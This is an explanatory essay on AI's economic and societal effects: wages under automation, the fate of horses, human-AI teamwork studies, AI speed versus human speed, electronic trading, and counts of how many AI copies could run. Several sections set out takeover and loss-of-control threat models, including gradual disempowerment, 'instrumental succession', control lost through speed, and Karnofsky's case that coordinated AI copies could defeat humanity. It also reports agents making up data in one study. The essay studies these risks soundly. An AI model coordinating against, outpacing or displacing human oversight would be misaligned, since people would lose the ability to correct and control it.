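Wages do not fall to zero. As compute becomes plentiful, its value, A, declines but levels off above zero, which contradicts Smith's claim that the value of compute rises without limit. That claim fits better with a second version of the model, in which AI also does scientific research. Each unit of compute then produces more as technology improves, so wages also rise under Restrepo's formula, though they remain a shrinking share of income.

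Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn more than in an economy without AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up an AGI-free zone, work in the old way and earn more. The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies would pay more for. Restrepo replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. But a tenant farmer owns no land and could lose everything the landlord gains.

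In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that he compares full automation with none, although today's economy is already partly automated. They also worry that the owners of AI could become rich enough to dominate politics, and that workers might then stop receiving the full value of what they produce.

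They add that full automation could be slow, because many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people. One of their examples was ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16 per cent despite huge increases in spending. That example is out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

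The economists Jones and Tonetti also expect slow change. In their growth model, automation speeds up growth, but this makes output only 4 per cent higher in 2040 and 19 per cent higher in 2060 than it would otherwise be. They attribute the slow change to "weak links", meaning that every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total production even if output of all the others is unlimited. People who did the scarce tasks would be in great demand. The economists based their figures on the history of automation, so the figures will be too low if AI learns new tasks faster than earlier machines took them over.

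In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if chips are scarce. If chips are plentiful and progress depends on new AI abilities, pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that requires it. Long-run gains can also take decades to reach workers. According to *Position*, real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 in Britain's first industrial revolution, while output per worker rose rapidly.

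### Horses and tractors

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus reprinted the chapter in 2015. Leontief wrote that displaced workers, like displaced horses, could not count on finding other work. He argued that lower wages might delay their replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch to tractors, but a horse needs a minimum amount of food and tractors keep improving.

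For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created work for horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900. According to the forum post *Learning more from horse employment history*, railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years, but they also brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them from there. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

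Engines that could do nearly all of a horse's work ended this growth. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) found in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to under 3 million in 1960. The change was gradual, and in 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors still kept draft animals. Feeding a horse took about three acres of cropland a year, so the decline freed nearly 90 million acres for other uses.

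Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. By ploughing an acre, the horse frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If that extra hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Horses lost their jobs even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930.

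The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects that comparing people to horses assumes AI will become a perfect substitute for people, which is the point in dispute. *What about the horses* argues that people can use new technology to produce more, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. This explains why past inventions raised wages, but it would not help a person whose only contribution was to operate a machine that could operate itself.

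Some customers also want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch for human struggle and achievement. If no amount of compute can replace an athlete, Restrepo's wage ceiling does not apply, and athletes' pay could rise with their fans' incomes. Restrepo doubts that this protects much work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Horses kept some work of this kind. Olmstead and Rhode note that the United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation, though far fewer than in 1918.

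The most important difference between people and horses is that people own the machines and can vote. Leontief remarked that horses would have fared very differently if they had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party. He proposed shorter working hours and income from outside the labour market. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. People could then live well even if wages were very low, provided they kept enough political power to insist on their share.

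Smith's essay on Noahpinion explains how people could lose their place in the economy as horses did. Horses lost theirs partly because they needed city land and human care, which owners could use more profitably elsewhere. The same could happen to people if AI companies outbid them for energy, much as Moravec feared. Smith thinks most governments would prevent this, and he favours laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use.

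### Displacement by delegation

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose this political power too. They describe how AI could replace people in the economy, culture and government, and how losing influence in one would weaken people in the others.

In the economy, people's work and spending influence what companies make. If most income goes to the owners of AI, companies have less reason to make what everyone else wants. In culture, people write, repeat and judge most ideas, which helps weed out ideas that harm the people who hold them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread widely without benefiting the people who read it. In government, AI could replace officials and soldiers, and strikes would then no longer be effective.

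These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could pay for lobbying and persuasion, and a government that depended on taxes from those companies would hesitate to restrain them. If a government did take control of the AI economy, it would become more powerful, and citizens might struggle to control it.

This argument probably underestimates the influence of voting. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. But pensioners have working relatives who expect pensions of their own, and governments still depend on those workers' taxes. No democracy has yet shown that it would look after its citizens if it needed almost none of them to work.

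*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes how people might hand power to AI while pursuing their own interests. An older theory holds that an AI system with almost any fixed goal would have reason to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because each would help it reach that goal. Estep argues that today's language models have no such goal, because they work on whatever their users ask. But their developers already do these things for them by guarding them against theft and tampering, raising money for chips and building more capable versions.

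Estep expects AI to make more and more of the decisions as developers use it to help with this work. He compares this to a car with two sets of controls, where the automatic system learns from everything the driver does and gradually takes over until the driver's steering wheel no longer works. At the AI company Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the adopted code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Engineers there now mainly direct and review its work.

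Those figures show that AI does the writing, but not who decides what to build, and people can control a design without carrying it out themselves. Estep's argument is stronger if reviewers can no longer understand what they approve, which he expects once AI surpasses them. He also asks whether developers would want to switch off a system that ran critical infrastructure. It is less clear that AI would pick up the developers' drive for growth and protection. Estep suggests it could, through training and delegation, but he offers no measurements of this happening.

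AI Impacts points out in its list of counterarguments that shareholders already control companies far more competent than they are. A retired teacher with shares in an airline cannot fly or repair a plane, but can vote for directors, collect dividends and sell the shares. Voters similarly dismiss governments whose work few of them could do. Shareholders and voters don't need to understand every decision, because they can judge the results and rely on auditors, courts and rival candidates to expose failures.

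That control would weaken if AI systems also did the auditing and competed for the directors' jobs. In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose companies that people own and AI systems run. Each company could hold property and make contracts. Its human owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate to act on the company's behalf, so that every action could be traced to an owner. Yet Arbel and colleagues expect the company's goals to generally match those of its AI managers, and they rely on fines and lawsuits to keep those managers law-abiding. People could own such a company and profit from it without choosing its goals.

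### Whether people still improve AI's work

Owners have more reason to keep people in charge if people improve the results. Chess provides the longest record of whether they do. In 1998, a year after Deep Blue defeated him, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at guiding their machines.

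Chess programs have since improved so much that people can add very little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every game ends in a draw. People remained useful partners for at least eight years after a machine beat the world champion, but not indefinitely. They may stay useful for longer in work where the goal is less clearly defined than in chess.

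Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve the result when the person was better alone, and to make it worse when the AI was. Combinations did relatively well at creating things, such as text, and poorly at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than today's.

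In a 2024 trial published in *JAMA Network Open*, Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on written medical cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access to GPT-4 evidently did not benefit from much of what it got right. Training might help them use it better, but a hospital that looked only at these scores would have reason to remove the doctor from the decision.

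Forecasting is a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. People could still improve the forecasts after such a tie if they and the bots made different mistakes, because averaging their forecasts would cancel some of the errors.

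### Jobs so far

Automation can affect pay and employment in opposite ways, so counting lost jobs misses part of its effect. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines take over the simpler tasks in a job, the remaining work demands more expertise. Some less expert workers have to leave, but those who stay may earn more. When machines take over the expert tasks, wages tend to fall, but more people can do the remaining work.

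The clearest signs so far concern young workers. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In their 2025 study, which used records from the payroll company ADP, the gap was 16 per cent. *Position* describes the 2025 result as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment, which is wrong because a gap in employment between occupations can also arise when young people find work elsewhere.

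The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment has not visibly fallen. This is consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff.

However, interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and firms often hire fewer people when borrowing becomes more expensive. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, gives some reason to suspect a wider slowdown. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

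## How much faster AI works than people

The speed of an AI system can mean how fast signals move through its chips, how fast it produces words, how soon it finishes a task, or how soon its work changes anything in the world. People who argue from speed often shift between these meanings. A chip's clock ticks hundreds of millions of times each time a typical brain cell fires, but a drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs years of trials.

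### Signals in chips and brains

AI chips such as Nvidia's run at about two billion clock cycles a second. Brain cells, or neurons, signal to each other by firing, at most a few hundred times a second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared a peak of 200 firings a second with a chip of about this speed, a ratio of ten million to one. The gap is larger for average firing rates, because neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, typically fire only a few times a second, as Zheng and Meister note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024).

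These ratios are a poor measure of the speed of thought, because a clock cycle and a neuron's firing do very different amounts of work. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. A chip needs a great many cycles to produce anything a user would notice. If a model runs on a chip with two billion cycles a second and produces 60 pieces of words a second, each piece takes more than 30 million cycles.

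Much of that time goes on moving data. To produce each piece of a word, the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion of them each time, each stored in one byte. Nvidia's B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, so it could produce at most 80 pieces a second for any one user, however fast its clock ran. Developers can split the model across several chips that read at the same time, but the chips have to wait for each other's results.

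### Reading, speaking and typing

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model, which Anthropic released in September 2026, produces 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on how much effort the user asks for. At the setting with the best test scores, it produces 62 tokens a second, or about 2,800 words a minute.

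Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic says its newer Fable 5.2 produces tokens up to 30 per cent faster, and up to 2.5 times faster in a mode that costs twice as much (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The chip company Cerebras says it runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for selected customers (Er, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, 2026).

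People are much slower. The New York Times (2024) described a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, who typed 51 words a minute on average. Zheng and Meister give 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 as the recommended pace for a spoken presentation. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies of reading in 2019 and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction.

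| Activity | Words per minute |
| --- | --- |
| Average typist | 51 |
| Advanced typist | 120 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 |
| Adult reading silently | 238 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 2,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | about 34,000 |

Someone who reads without a break can therefore follow only about a twelfth of what a single copy of Fable 5.1 writes.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tested whether typing and speaking are slow only because fingers and tongues are. They estimated how much information people handle per second in many kinds of task, including some that need almost no movement. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Ten bits a second is like picking one of about 1,000 equally likely options every second.

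For the advanced typist, they calculate:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Each character of English text carries only about one bit of information because English is predictable. After "q", for example, the next letter is almost always "u".

Mental feats that depend little on finger speed give similar results. One champion studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The record for memorising strings of ones and zeros is 1,467 digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

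Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, though Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The omission matters a good deal when comparing people with a robot that climbs stairs, but little when comparing them with a model that writes contracts.

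The result also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, cites estimates of 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and 13 measured by its words. Zheng and Meister's figures range from about 5 for memorising digits to up to 50 for recognising objects. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that these figures cover only choices that show in behaviour, so the speed of a person's inner planning remains an open question.

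Fable 5.1 produces about 230 bits a second by the typing formula, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 2,800. Zheng and Meister predict that once the last human driver retires, engineers could redesign roads for machines that think in thousands of bits a second, and people should then keep off them as snails should keep off highways. But the formula overstates what the models do, because it scores a rambling answer higher than a short one with the same content. A slow person may also get further than a fast model by having a better idea.

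### Time to finish a task

A model that writes quickly may still take a long time to finish. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task on a set of demanding tests and took more than four minutes to start its answers, according to figures from Artificial Analysis that O’Shei discusses in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026). Even at Fable 5.1's pace, 45 minutes is long enough to write about 125,000 words, the length of a long novel. Models use much of their output to reason, try things and correct themselves before they answer, and they also wait for the software tools they use. Fable 5.2 generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model in these tests.

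The next question is how much of the time saved survives checking. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave models realistic assignments from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Experts needed 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But an expert also needed 109 minutes to review a piece of work, and GPT-5's was good enough only 39 per cent of the time, judging by blind comparisons with experts' own. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever it fails, the average time is:

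model's time + review time + chance of failure × expert's time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. Asking GPT-5 again until it succeeds raises the figure to 1.39.

Models have improved since then. A success rate of 80 per cent would make the expert about twice as fast under the first method. But even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the expert only 3.7 times faster, because reviewing its work would still take 109 minutes. A firm that trusted GPT-5 enough to skip the review would get the full 90-fold speedup. Competition on speed therefore pushes firms to stop checking, as the company in Hendrycks's story did to save money.

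Other studies also found that checking AI's work uses up much of the time it saves. Wang, Shao and colleagues compared AI agents with 48 human workers in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). The agents took 88 per cent less time, but their work was worse and they sometimes made up data. Workers who used AI for individual steps were 24 per cent faster, while those who handed it whole tasks were 18 per cent slower, mostly because they had to check and repair the results.

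METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own software projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer on those tasks, though afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Some programmers had withheld tasks because they might have to do them without AI, so the estimate probably understated the benefit.

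More recent models still leave work for the reviewer. The research group Epoch AI gave models assignments from its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models as it would grade employees. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A later round tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

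### The part that does not speed up

The expert's review is an example of a limit that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90 per cent of a job runs 100 times faster and the rest stays at the same speed, the whole job runs about 9.2 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.009)). Making that 90 per cent a million times faster would raise the overall speedup to just under 10 times.

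Laboratory work often includes long steps that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose an eight-week experiment on human cells takes four weeks of planning and analysis and four weeks of growing and treating the cells. If AI does the planning and analysis 100 times faster, the experiment still takes slightly more than four weeks. Robots could work through the night, but most human cells in a dish need about a day to divide. Mathematics doesn't involve this kind of waiting. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours.

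In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about 11 months later. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, and approval procedures also cause delays. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. The FDA's meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

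Faster design does not remove the delays in construction caused by materials and permissions. Concrete takes time to harden, and engineers usually judge it by its strength after 28 days. New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American plant that opened in 2023 had applied for its connection nearly five years earlier.

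People can shorten some of these waits. COVID vaccines took months instead of the usual years partly because companies ran trial stages side by side and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A laboratory with more good ideas can also test 50 of them in the same four weeks, so it makes more discoveries in a year even though no single experiment finishes sooner. Amdahl's law therefore limits how quickly AI can complete one project more than it limits how much AI can get done overall.

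### What happened when trading became electronic

In financial markets, people performed almost every slow step, so machines could remove those steps. Until the 1990s, most traders of futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) stood in pits on an exchange floor, shouting and making hand signals. In 1997, the London exchange LIFFE still handled most trading in German government bond futures this way. A Frankfurt rival, DTB, offered the same trade on screens for lower fees, and by the end of 1998 it had nearly all the business. LIFFE then switched to screens and closed its pits. In Chicago, CME Group closed most of its futures pits in 2015, when they handled only 1 per cent of its futures trading.

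In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to carry out a small order and handled 79 per cent of trading in the shares it listed. By October 2009, according to its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the average time had fallen to 0.7 seconds and its share of trading to 25 per cent, as electronic rivals took most of the business.

Trading firms then competed to reduce latency, the delay between an event in the market and the arrival of a trader's response. When the price of a share-index future rises in Chicago, a fund that tracks the same index in New York is briefly too cheap. The first order to arrive takes all the profit, so a tiny lead is worth a lot of money. In 2010 the company Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between the two markets that cut the round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, and competitors soon beat it with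 microwave links.

Budish, Cramton and Shim found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that these mispricings lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a light. The average profit per mispricing hardly changed, so the race to trade faster determined who got the profit without reducing it.

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already falling dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator traced the fall to a fund company's program for selling 75,000 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds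 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares had sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that day. He pleaded guilty, but researchers still disagree about how much those orders contributed to the crash.

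Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading when prices move too far. In June 2010 they introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and later replaced these with moving price limits. Since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index has stopped the whole American share market for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes it for the day. The 15-minute halt happened four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

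A firm's staff may be too slow to stop its software. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

Floor traders lost their economic role within about two decades, but people kept control of the markets. They own the exchanges, write the rules and can undo trades. That control depends on every order passing through an exchange, so that a pause stops everyone at once, and on people having agreed on the rules beforehand, since nobody could have weighed up the situation in those 14 seconds. AI agents that work for thousands of companies in dozens of countries don't all act through one system that a regulator could pause.

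### Losing control through speed

In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, Grace, Young and Hart compare keeping control of fast-moving events to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to react. People need time to notice problems, foresee new ones and understand a situation before they choose what to do.

In one version of the argument, AI acts much faster than the people it replaces, as in trading. In other versions, new AI systems, new weapons or changes in society arrive too quickly for people to adapt, which could happen even if AI didn't react in thousandths of a second. For example, governments that need ten years to negotiate a treaty might be unable to keep up if a new kind of weapon appeared every six months.

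MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 being made in ten years. Living through that decade would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

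Slow experiments and construction offer some protection, because they delay new weapons as well as new medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than particle physics or drug development. The danger is therefore greatest from threats that are mainly software, such as cyberattacks, which can spread without a factory or a permit.

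Amdahl's law also bears on the reply that AI will speed up people's responses. Suppose a committee spends nine days gathering facts and drafting options and one day discussing them. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the committee can decide in just over a day, which nearly keeps pace with a tenfold acceleration. But the members would then have to rely on the AI's account of the facts, because checking it could take another nine days. The reply is strongest where checking is quick. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so a mathematician only has to read the theorem and its definitions, but there is no such check for an account of a foreign government's intentions.

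### How fast organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that how fast this happens will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to study whether simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. They also doubt that AI can yet speed up its own development unaided. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, leading agents produced papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

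*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention. Older technologies often spread slowly too. American factories had electric motors by the 1890s but gained little from them until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around them.

Slow organisations can hold back AI only where nobody is free to go around them. LIFFE was slow to change, but this did not slow the market, because the exchange's customers could leave for Frankfurt. Drug companies cannot avoid clinical trials in the same way, because the law requires trials of every company that wants to sell in the country. But a government may relax its rules if it believes a foreign rival is moving faster.

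## How many AI systems can run, and whether they act together

An AI system that worked no faster than a person could still outcompete people if its owner could run enough copies. Karnofsky argued this in a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Bostrom and others had described machines far more intelligent than any human. Karnofsky claimed that hundreds of millions of machines of roughly human ability could also defeat humanity if they worked together.

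### Karnofsky's estimate

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training already has enough chips to run a great many copies. Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as adding two numbers. Karnofsky took figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had used the brain's estimated computing power to guess what human-level AI would need. He assumed that such a system might arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP a second:

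10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and research ways for each copy to run on fewer.

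The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run a copy. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy was about ten times higher, which would cut the number of copies from 300 million to 30 million for the same amount of training.

Training runs are still much smaller than Karnofsky assumed. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute could run only 160,000 of Karnofsky's copies for a year. Developers seldom publish these figures, so there may have been larger runs.

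But a developer can also run copies on chips it did not use for training. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so at full speed these chips could run 150 million of Karnofsky's copies. In practice, chips that run models spend much of their time waiting for data. At 5 to 30 per cent of full speed, they could run 7.5 to 45 million copies.

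### Counting in tokens

Another method is to estimate how many tokens the chips can produce in a day, then divide by the number a model needs to do a person's daily work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) applies this method to GPT-5, starting from an estimate that the model produced 19 trillion tokens a day.

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure GPT-5 would match 80 million people. But models often need more tokens for the same work. On a set of software tasks from METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and GPT-5 would match 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around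 300 million.

The same conversion works for the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It estimates how many tokens a second they could produce with a model like Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to take into account. Dividing a day's output by 0.8 to 8 million tokens gives these figures:

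| Text the model takes into account | Tokens per second | Human working days matched each day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

The lower two rows are more realistic for agents, which repeatedly reread long files and records of their own earlier steps. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so by December 2026 those two rows would range from roughly 16 million to 2 billion. The conversion assumes that Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did, which may be wrong by a large factor, but it fits what heavy users consume. Meta's staff used about 1 million output tokens each per day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7.

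In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate how many AI agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can make between 2025 and 2027. They find that these chips could run enough of today's most capable agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is 33 to 167 million agents, because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

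Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions is therefore reasonable for the whole world in the next few years, but too high for any one developer. Companies also need many of their chips for training and experiments, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing to run models. These estimates of how many AI systems could run count hours of work rather than employees, since the latest models still fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch's tests.

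### How fast the number grows

According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips also have faster memory and faster links to each other, which matter a great deal for running agents. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced a measure that includes memory and link speed. Two more years of 4.6-fold annual growth would multiply the number of agents by 21, compared with about seven at the 2.6-fold rate. Epoch expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

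Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is still far faster than any human workforce grows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the total mental work AI does was growing more than 500 times faster than the human total.

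The number of copies also determines how abruptly human-level AI would change the world. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, points out that if each copy needed a huge amount of computing power, very little would change at first. Adding a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be more like doubling the US workforce.

People already direct several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1 per cent of daily users at OpenAI regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That equals seven or eight people's working days.

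### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest public example of many agents working on a single problem is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents, and OpenAI says they reached the result about 88 hours after it launched the first one. If all of them ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

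According to further OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents produced about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages on this problem. For 10,000 agents, this comes to about 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or some 48,000 tokens (the length of a short novel) per message. The agents therefore seem to have spent most of their effort working alone. Their messages could have directly linked at most about 5 per cent of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of agents.

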